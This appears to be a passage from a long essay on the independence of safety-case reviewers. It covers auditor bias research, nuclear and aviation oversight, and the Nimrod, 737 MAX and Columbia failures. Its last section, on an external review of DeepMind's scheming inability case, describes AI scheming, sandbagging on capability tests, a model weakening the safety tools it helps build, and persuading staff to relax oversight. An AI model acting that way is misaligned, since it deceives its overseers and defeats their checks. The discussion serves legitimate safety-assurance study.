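Accountants have argued for decades about whether auditors can be independent of the clients who pay them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual loss of independence "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far it has gone. On this theory, an auditor gives a client the benefit of the doubt on a small matter and then uses that decision as the starting point for later judgements, without ever deciding to deceive investors.

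*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people affiliated with an interested party believe what they say on its behalf, by comparing their public statements with their private judgements. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public statements, even though the experimenters gave participants a clear incentive to be objective, so the participants apparently believed their own biased assessments.

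This seems to conflict with Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly as soon as their incentives changed. The difference may be how much interpretation the task requires. An auditor who writes down a reading he never took almost certainly knows he is doing so. Valuing a company or judging whether a safety argument holds takes more interpretation, so a biased person can weigh every item in good faith and still reach the convenient answer. In Martin's summary of *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements, and people can't remove the bias by trying. Safety cases for new technologies contain a great deal of ambiguity, so sincere bias is likely to be a larger part of the problem there than it was in Gujarat, and rewarding accuracy is likely to help less.

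Structured methods may not solve this problem either. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with some training in credibility assessment a summary of a child sexual abuse case. Each participant was working for the defence, for the victim's side or for the court. Half of them used a matrix to compare every hypothesis with every piece of evidence, as intelligence analysts also do. The client did not significantly affect how credible participants found the allegation. But participants on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those on the victim's side, and the matrix did not significantly reduce that difference.

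The result shows why a review shouldn't be judged by its verdict alone, because two reviewers can reach the same conclusion and still leave readers with very different impressions of the evidence. It is also a reason not to exaggerate the effect of being hired. The participants took part online for a voucher of five or seven euros, and many were students, so their loyalty to a client was probably weak. In earlier experiments that Otzipka and Volbert review, one team created the bias with letters from the two sides, and another tried something similar and failed.

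### Why declaring the payment may not help

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort and doesn't change anyone's business relationships.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people who hear about an adviser's conflict don't discount the advice as much as they should, and that the adviser may exaggerate more after disclosing it. An adviser who has warned the listener may feel morally free to exaggerate, and may also do so deliberately because he expects the listener to discount what he says. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tested both explanations and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased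 advice.

Disclosing a reviewer's fee can leave the reader further from the truth. In an invented example, a plan deserves a safety rating of 50 out of 100. If the reviewer keeps quiet about the fee, he rates the plan 60 and the reader believes him. If the fee is disclosed, he rates it 75, and the suspicious reader takes off 10 points, which leaves 65. Disclosure would have helped if the reader had taken off enough, but the reader has no way of knowing how much that is.

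Disclosure has worked better in other experiments, especially those that include feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to fields such as medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Dismissing a liar is much easier than deciding what to do with a competent expert who sincerely believes a biased conclusion.

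Cain and colleagues still saw value in transparency, provided that nobody treats it as a substitute for removing the conflict. Disclosure can also prevent some conflicts, because an adviser who would have to declare a payment may refuse it. And a statement such as "the company paid for this review" gives readers a reason to ask for a second reviewer, which is more useful than guessing the size of the bias.

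### Reputation, lawsuits and the case for paid reviewers

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that the fees companies pay their auditors compromise the auditors' judgment. The paper examines going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not be able to stay in business. Companies dislike these warnings, and an auditor who also earns large consulting fees from a company has more to lose by issuing one. But auditors with higher consulting fees were not significantly less likely to issue the warning, and neither audit fees nor total fees made a difference.

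The usual explanation is that protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits matter more to an audit firm than keeping any one client. If a company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see which firm signed it. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* even reports that, among financially stressed manufacturers, higher audit fees went with more warnings. The companies were not buying silence with those fees, though auditors may have charged more where they saw more risk.

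*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that measures such as going-concern opinions lack the power to detect a real effect. Reputation and liability should also work best on going-concern opinions, because the warning is public and the company either survives or doesn't. Smaller judgements get less attention. In US company filings from the first half of 2001, companies that bought more consulting and other services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which resembles the Gujarat readings just under the limit. There was no link with other earnings targets, but these companies also reported larger accounting adjustments of the kind that depend on managers' judgement.

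More importantly, the client pays all of the auditors in these studies. DeFond and colleagues compared auditors who earned more from a client with auditors who earned less, so they could not see the effect of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. The Gujarat experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors. The two results are therefore compatible. An extra consulting contract may do little harm to an auditor with a valuable reputation, but one can still doubt that the reputation makes up for the client's power to choose.

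Reputation can also encourage leniency, depending on whose opinion matters to the reviewer. A Gujarat auditor could gain business by being known among factory owners as lenient. Duflo and colleagues nevertheless mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in that market. They expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, but add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough without oversight. Deck and Tracy concluded from an experiment on advisers with reputations to protect (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*) that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

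Reputation can discipline a reviewer only if people eventually learn that the review was wrong. An auditor's mistake may come to light within a year, but a reviewer who approves a system with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and her reputation may grow in the meantime. Reputation therefore disciplines reviewers least on the rare, severe risks that many safety cases address, unless other experts can check the reasoning before anything goes wrong.

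### From hired auditors to employees

An employee usually has more to lose than an auditor. A Gujarat audit team working at its limit of 15 plants would lose about 7% of its audits if one plant dropped it. A salaried reviewer who loses her job loses her whole salary, and perhaps shares and friends too. If reviewers withhold or soften findings because they depend on a client, they should do so more when they depend on a single employer.

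A company can drop an outside auditor without giving a reason, but firing an employee after a critical report may be slow, visible and in some places illegal. An in-house reviewer normally receives her salary whatever she writes about a particular project, and she doesn't have to bid for the next one. The pressure on her is more likely to come through promotions, bonuses and assignments, where a manager can always give another reason for the decision.

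Sincere bias is probably the greater danger for employees. The forensic experts changed their scores after a short stay and a meeting with a lawyer, while an employee may spend years among the people whose work she reviews. She may share their aim of making the system safe, which should make her less willing to hide a known flaw but doesn't protect her from overlooking one. If she joined the company because she thought it more careful than its rivals, she also has a non-financial reason to believe its safety case. A steady salary can make people feel more neutral than they are, as may have happened with the public-sector experts who thought only private practitioners were vulnerable.

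The employer's motive also matters. Gujarat's factories needed audits to satisfy a regulator and had little use for the information. A company that appoints a challenger to catch its own mistakes wants accurate findings, at least while changes are still easy to make. Once a launch date is fixed and the company needs the review to persuade outsiders, its motive is closer to that of the Gujarat factories, so the same employee could face quite different pressures at different stages of a project.

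There is some evidence that an employee's position within an organisation affects her accuracy. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency that rated securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a company needn't assume that all its employees are equally compromised. However, this was one agency, and staff weren't randomly assigned to the teams. The surveillance team may have had more skill or better information.

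An employee's inside knowledge complicates the comparison further. Suppose an employee would notice 80% of the serious flaws in a safety case but report only half of those, while an outsider would notice 40% and report nearly all. Each would bring about 40% of the flaws to the people who decide. Better protection for the employee could then raise her share well above the outsider's, and better access could do the same for the outsider. No study gives real values for these percentages, but the example shows why the evidence on hired auditors isn't enough to decide whether to employ the challenger. That evidence does give good reasons to expect leniency from an employee under ordinary conditions, but the terms of appointment could change some of those conditions.

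### Reviewers who depend on access

Some reviewers take no money from the organisation but can't work without its documents, staff or systems. Examples are METR, when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and university researchers who study a company's internal data.

An unpaid reviewer needn't worry about the next invoice, but all four routes remain possible. The organisation can invite friendly reviewers and be slow to answer the others. It can insist on confidentiality terms that make the reviewer leave out a finding readers need. A reviewer who wants to come back next year may soften the wording, particularly if this kind of access gives her group its standing or attracts its donors. She may have more to lose than a consultant with a dozen clients, because few organisations have the systems she wants to study.

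Reviewers can also become sincerely biased without being paid. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, affiliation alone shifted private judgements. A reviewer who has spent weeks with helpful engineers and been trusted with their secrets may start to give them the benefit of the doubt.

Apart from the affiliation experiments, this is an argument by analogy. None of the experiments compared reviewers who needed continued access with reviewers who did not. A test could give every reviewer the same safety case with known flaws, and tell half of them that the company will decide after reading the review whether to invite them back. If those reviewers found as many flaws as the others but described them more mildly, a company could reduce this softening by guaranteeing future access in advance.

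## In-house challenge of safety cases in nuclear power, defence, aviation and spaceflight

Several older industries have accepted in-house reviewers for decades, and rely on the terms of the job to guard against leniency. A carmaker, chemical plant or nuclear operator can often use its own staff to judge whether a system is safe, provided they are independent enough of the people who built it. The rules define that independence mostly by who reports to whom.

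### Degrees of separation in engineering standards

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, by how often they may fail. A function that acts only when something goes wrong must fail on fewer than one in ten demands at SIL 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

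The standard also sets out how independent the assessors of these systems must be. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment, but may work in the same department as those who do. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and other resources. An independent person is enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. For SIL 2 and SIL 3, a table from the standard in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* gives two options, and the choice depends on the circumstances. A new or unusually complex design is a reason to choose the more independent assessor.

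The "organisation" need not be another company. According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, which cites a note in the standard, a company can meet the requirement with its own people if they are skilled in risk assessment and separate from the developers in management and resources. A small firm, however, may need an outsider even for the lowest grade, because everyone who understands the system helped to build it.

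Companies may also have some choice about which rules apply. The engineering company ABB points out that IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, is more relaxed and does not tie the assessor's independence to the SIL or the consequences of failure. ABB advises companies to decide at the start which standard to follow. This is good advice because a company that decides late can pick the standard under which its existing reviewer qualifies.

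ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, sets out four levels of independence in Part 2, whose most recent edition is ISO (2018). The trade site 42how explains the levels as follows.

| Level | Who carries out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The review is only advisable, but if it happens, someone other than the author should do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
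| I2 | Someone from another team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from another department or organisation, independent of the authors' department in management, resources and release authority |

ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* explains that the independence of the assessment rises with the danger a fault would pose. I3 includes independence in release authority, which is the right to declare a product ready. Without that requirement, a reviewer could have her own manager and budget but still work for a department that has promised to release the braking software on Friday.

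Even the highest level, I3, does not require a reviewer from another company. An I3 reviewer has independence of authority, and her separate budget gives her some independence of interest. But she still works for a company that loses money when a car is late, and nothing in the levels gives her independence of belief or error. The levels seem to rest on the judgement of the engineers who wrote the standards, because nobody appears to have tested whether an independent department finds more flaws than an independent person.

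### Three layers in British nuclear power

A British nuclear operator holds a site licence with conditions, and three groups can object to its safety cases. The operator first has each case reviewed by employees who took no part in writing it, a step some operators call independent nuclear safety assessment. A nuclear safety committee then advises on safety matters that the operator refers to it. Finally, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can refuse permission.

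The licence requires the committee to have at least one member who is independent of the licensee's operation, and at least one such member must attend every meeting. The committee has no veto, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must notify ONR and give its reasons.

ONR tells its inspectors what to look for in ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023). A challenger counts as independent if he or she has no line management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea. Inspectors should also check the terms on which challengers work:

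- Challengers report to the most senior nuclear safety director and, through that person, have direct access to the board.
- The in-house oversight team can look into any area where nuclear or radiological safety is at stake.
- When challengers send a letter of safety concern, managers reply formally, and if they decide not to act they record why.
- Significant steps, such as returning a plant to service, need the oversight team's agreement.
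- Nobody assesses their own work.

These terms cover how objections are reported and acted on at least as much as how flaws are found. A manager can still reject an objection, but has to do so in writing, and the board can see whether anyone has dealt with it. On most matters the challengers can only advise managers to stop, but the plant cannot restart without their agreement.

ONR also separates challenge from advice, though many companies mix them up. An adviser helps a project team write a better safety case and may have a stake in the project. Good advice leaves less for the challenger to catch, but someone who has spent six months advising the team has helped to shape the argument and can no longer review it independently.

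The guide covers independence of interest in less detail. It rules out a vested interest in the activity under review, but sets no terms for the challengers' pay, bonuses or promotion. An operator could therefore follow every item in the list and still pay its reviewers a bonus that depends on the plant's output. ONR gives more guidance on shared blind spots. It suggests bringing in qualified people from other industries, and having other organisations, such as other licensees, review how an operator runs its challenge.

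None of this guidance is law, and an operator may use another approach if it can justify it. The industry also has its own manual, the Safety Directors' Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), which is a later issue than the 2018 one ONR cites. The manual's sponsor is a director at AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. So the reviewed organisations are helping to define good challenge, though it is hard to see who else would know enough about the work to write the manual.

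The three layers protect the public only to the extent that each does its own checking. Suppose the in-house reviewers miss 20% of serious flaws, and a regulator that reads every case misses 20% of those that remain. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of flaws get past both. If the regulator instead trusts the in-house reviewers and reads only half of the cases, the share rises to 12%, even though neither has become worse at finding flaws. ONR says that confidence in an operator's internal challenge can help ONR target its resources. This is sensible for a regulator with limited staff, as long as it also checks some of the cases it expects to be good.

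### What a record of accidents leaves out

Far more is known about in-house challenges that failed than about those that succeeded. After a fatal accident, a government may order an inquiry with access to private e-mails and minutes, whereas a reviewer who stops a dangerous modification may leave only a few memos in a company archive. The public would hear mostly about failures whether reviewers caught 990 of every 1,000 serious flaws or only 500. The losses of Nimrod XV230, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the space shuttle Columbia therefore can't show how often in-house challenge fails, but they do show in unusual detail how it can fail.

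### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe low in the fuselage. The pipe dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the danger had existed for many years.

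The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The arrangement looked respectable on paper because a separate firm was there to check the work.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each party relied on work that nobody had checked. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe, listed as H73. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the work was complete and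 deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to them and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully either. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. When the team later worked through the remaining hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave recalled in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

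BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). QinetiQ first responded that it would take time to digest the findings and would seek to learn from them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

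QinetiQ had independence of authority, since BAE Systems could not order it to approve anything, but it lacked independence of belief. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and people who think they know the answer have little reason to read the evidence. QinetiQ also had a financial reason to be easy to work with. It had once been part of the ministry and continued to advise it after being sold, an arrangement that Parliament's spending watchdog criticised, according to ITPro's *Qinetiq deal cost taxpayers £100 million*. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "lax and compliant", but in his summary he emphasised complacency more than money.

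The challenge therefore failed at the first step, which was to find the flaw. H73 was already on the list, and anyone who had counted the open entries would have known the analysis was unfinished. A reviewer's independence is no use if the reviewer doesn't read the safety case. Rules about reporting lines can't show whether the reviewer has read it, but asking for detailed written questions about the evidence probably would.

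Auditors can also read a great deal without noticing that a safety case is inadequate. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The problem also occurs outside large engineering projects. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* makes the comparison with a butcher whose food safety plan contained physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled. Environmental health officers, who did not work for him, failed to notice these claims before an outbreak of food poisoning.

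#### The warning from inside the RAF

Eight years before the accident, an internal RAF review team had done better than QinetiQ. In 1997 two senior officers asked the service's Inspectorate of Flight Safety to examine how well the Nimrod fleet was being kept airworthy. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, quotes the team's report. The team warned of low manning, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and asked for management "closely attuned to the incipient threat to safe standards".

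Notes of a meeting two months later described these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Over the following years the ministry lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety, its full airworthiness audits and the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, while its logistics organisation tried to cut costs by 20%. The leader of the Nimrod project team told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of senior oversight above him.

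These inside reviewers were willing to find and report problems, but their challenge went no further because the people with the power to act on it did not. The team deserves only limited credit, since the quoted passages warn about staffing and management in general and do not mention the hot pipe. Heeding them might have led to a more careful safety case, or it might only have improved the squadron's staffing. Still, the service's own inspectors gave a warning that *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* calls prescient, while the outside adviser gave none, which suggests that hiring an outside firm is not enough to secure independent challenge.

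#### Bringing the safety case home

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Authors need to know how the aircraft behaves in service, but none of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped with the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed. He wanted an airworthiness authority independent of the project teams to challenge safety cases.

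The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and the new body, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened on 1 April 2010, according to MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The MAA is part of the Ministry of Defence, so the ministry responded to an outside adviser's failure by creating an in-house regulator with more power and fewer ties to the projects. One of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave hoped would stop authors from assuming safety and then collecting support for it. MAA's *MASSC*, its manual on safety cases, keeps the old name but has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

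### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation goes further than British nuclear practice, because some of a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before airlines can use it. It has too few specialists to check every part, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. Since 2009 Boeing has had a general authorisation under which some of its engineers, called authorised representatives, approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them and makes decisions about their careers. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and dealt with them more directly.

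The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators and experts, found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that, in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about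 what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision.

The committee's report says that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although some authorised representatives knew of the test. The report also says that in 2013 Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

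The representatives lacked independence of interest and authority because the company that wanted the approval controlled their careers. On the simulator test, the challenge stopped at the second step. Someone had found the problem, and people whose job was to represent the regulator knew about it, but the information did not reach the regulator, so a better test pilot would not have helped.

The FAA was also a weaker check on Boeing than its formal powers suggest. The House committee described cases in which FAA technical specialists, whose pay did not depend on Boeing, reported a problem and their own managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. One case concerned protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

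Not every investigator blamed delegation. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended improving it. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. American flying also became much safer during decades when delegation was in use, although that doesn't show that delegation was the reason.

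Congress kept the system, but a law of December 2020 gave the FAA a say in the choice of individual representatives and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the representatives' management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel said retaliation was still possible through salaries and through the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs first. ONR's guidance leaves the same gap, because even a reviewer outside the project manager's reporting line has her pay decided by someone in the company.

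### Columbia and the technical authority

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle flew for 16 days with a hole that nobody had seen. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in the first volume of its report (2003), found that engineers had worried about the foam that had struck the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. They made three requests for images of the wing, and managers turned down or cancelled all of them. The managers saw foam strikes as a maintenance problem because earlier flights had survived them. The Board observed that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when they would normally have expected managers to prove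 that it was safe. Without the images, the engineers could not prove the danger. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail protesting against the refusal but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

NASA employed safety staff for such situations. They attended the meetings about the foam, but the Board found that they were party to the analysis and its conclusions rather than an independent source of questions. They also depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The programme was under pressure to deliver a major part of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had distributed a screen saver that counted down to that date.

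As with the Nimrod, years of successful flights had persuaded managers and safety staff that a known defect was harmless, so they lacked independence of belief. The engineers had independence of belief but lacked independence of authority, since they needed the programme's permission to get the evidence. Their suspicion reached some managers but never became a finding, so the challenge stopped partly between finding and reporting, and partly because the people who heard the requests did not act. The Board thought that NASA could perhaps have rescued the crew with another shuttle if it had discovered the damage early enough, though a rescue would have been risky and might have failed.

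The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant waivers from them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

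The power over waivers matters most in this design. Before the accident, the manager who needed a launch could also waive a requirement that had not been met. Under the Board's proposal, that manager would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an early launch. This authority could stay inside NASA. One of the Board's models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which also relies on in-house staff. The Navy created it after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963 and has not lost a submarine certified under it, though the Navy has had only a limited number of submarines and changed many other things after 1963.

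NASA first set up a central technical authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 it moved to a looser arrangement, in which engineers, safety specialists and medical officers hold technical authority at its centres. Their funding and reporting lines are separate from the programmes, but they work alongside programme staff every day. This contact helps them learn about problems early, but it also creates a risk that they will gradually come to see problems as normal, as the safety staff did before 2003.

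An early test came in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared it "no-go" because foam could still break off one part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard them and decided to launch. He argued that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. For the same reason, Scolese and O'Connor did not fight the decision, though they kept their objections on the record.

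Discovery landed safely that July, but that doesn't show who was right. In a formal review, two employees had told the head of their own agency not to launch, and he had to answer them before he could go ahead.

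## Reviewing a safety case step by step

QinetiQ had the standing to challenge the Nimrod safety case, but signed it off without reading BAE Systems' reports. A reviewer therefore needs a procedure as well as standing. A recent outside review of a safety case from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind is a useful example because the reviewers published an account of each step, including one that didn't help much.

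### The case and its reviewers

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of AI models' stealth and situational awareness, and a safety case based on the results. The safety case covered scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind made an inability argument, claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

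The argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, knowing what it is and where it is running). The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to the tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. A few had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

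DeepMind did not employ the reviewers and could not overrule them. They still had a reason to be gentle, because harsh criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. They acknowledged this risk and said they had taken care to be constructive.

Their method was Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed for safety cases in general. Writers break a case's main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The writers also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each. Some doubt may remain, provided someone has examined it and consciously accepted it.

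Robin Bloomfield, who helped devise Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the DeepMind review. The team therefore had expert help with the method but was unlikely to ask whether the method suited the job.

### The decision and the claim

The reviewers first tried to find out which decision the safety case supported, but could not. DeepMind cites the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, so it may have played a part in the release. But in a later version of its safety framework, DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

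Barrett and colleagues then judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. They found no log of possible hazards, for example, and no targets for reducing risk. These are serious gaps in a case for releasing a model, but much less serious in a research paper that shows what such a case could look like. The review therefore suggests that if DeepMind relied on this safety case to deploy the model, it relied on an incomplete one. Barrett and colleagues do not report what DeepMind thought of their draft, so readers have only one side of the argument. A reviewer should first ask, in writing, what the safety case is for.

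The next step was to make the main claim precise, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of its terms needed clearer definitions.

| Part of the claim | What was unclear | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | DeepMind gave no threshold | Set their own: over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, from one incident |
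| The model | It could mean the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitors | Drew a system of 11 components, of which DeepMind's tests examine one |
| Internal deployment | It could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with some 185,000 employees | Considered both |
| Duration | DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable limits | Asked for conditions under which the case would lapse |

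An inability argument is particularly hard to keep valid over time. Planning and understanding other people's beliefs make an AI product more useful, but also make deception easier. DeepMind will therefore be working to give its models some of the abilities that the safety case depends on them lacking.

The claim was also broader than the text around it, which is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

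### Routes to harm

Like the challenger of a scenario exercise, a reviewer should make a separate list first, in this case of the ways the system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend this too, but all six had read DeepMind's paper before they began their list. That may have kept them closer to DeepMind's way of thinking than they intended. They worked out four routes:

- A misaligned model weakens the safety tools it helps to build, and a later model exploits the weakness.
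- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they supervise.
- A misaligned model attacks directly, through a chain of steps that each look harmless.
- An employee mistakenly gives an AI agent too much access.

In one example of the last route, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system. A colleague approves the change, which later causes an outage for airlines and payment companies that use Google's cloud services. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause the outage, so it could happen even if DeepMind's tests were perfectly accurate. Such an accident counts against the safety case because DeepMind chose a broad claim, though it would be irrelevant to a claim limited to scheming.

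The reviewers called their examples of this route moderately plausible unless DeepMind had additional defences. They had no data on how often such mistakes happen and no description of the company's internal controls. An inside reviewer could have said which of these routes DeepMind had already blocked.

### Inferences and defeaters

Two reviewers then checked whether each conclusion followed from the claims beneath it. Each reviewer took one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work.

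DeepMind's central inference is valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. The reviewers still advised DeepMind to show that the model lacks both. They argued that a stealthy model without awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and that an aware model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. These are objections to the premise that harm requires both abilities, so DeepMind would need to defend it.

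A better reason for their advice is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and spoil both the stealth and awareness results at once. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are unrelated, DeepMind can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one, but only 81% sure that it lacks both. If the main doubt is sandbagging, DeepMind can be little more than 90% sure that the model lacks at least one.

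Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence doesn't justify the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. The DeepMind reviewers listed 20 defeaters and attached each to the step it threatened. DeepMind had already identified ten of them, including the possibility that an AI could act too fast for its overseers. The other ten included the objection that the tests mostly examined the language model alone, although stealth could also come from the tools around it.

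DeepMind deserves credit for publishing half of the listed defeaters itself. But it left them open, saying only that they were important but that the safety case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, whoever writes a safety case must show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept the doubt and give reasons.

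When a reviewer has 20 defeaters to work through, the order matters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest ranking them by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to hold, and how much effort they would take to settle. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from published cases into types, and a reviewer could use it as a checklist to find more.

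### An attack on one premise

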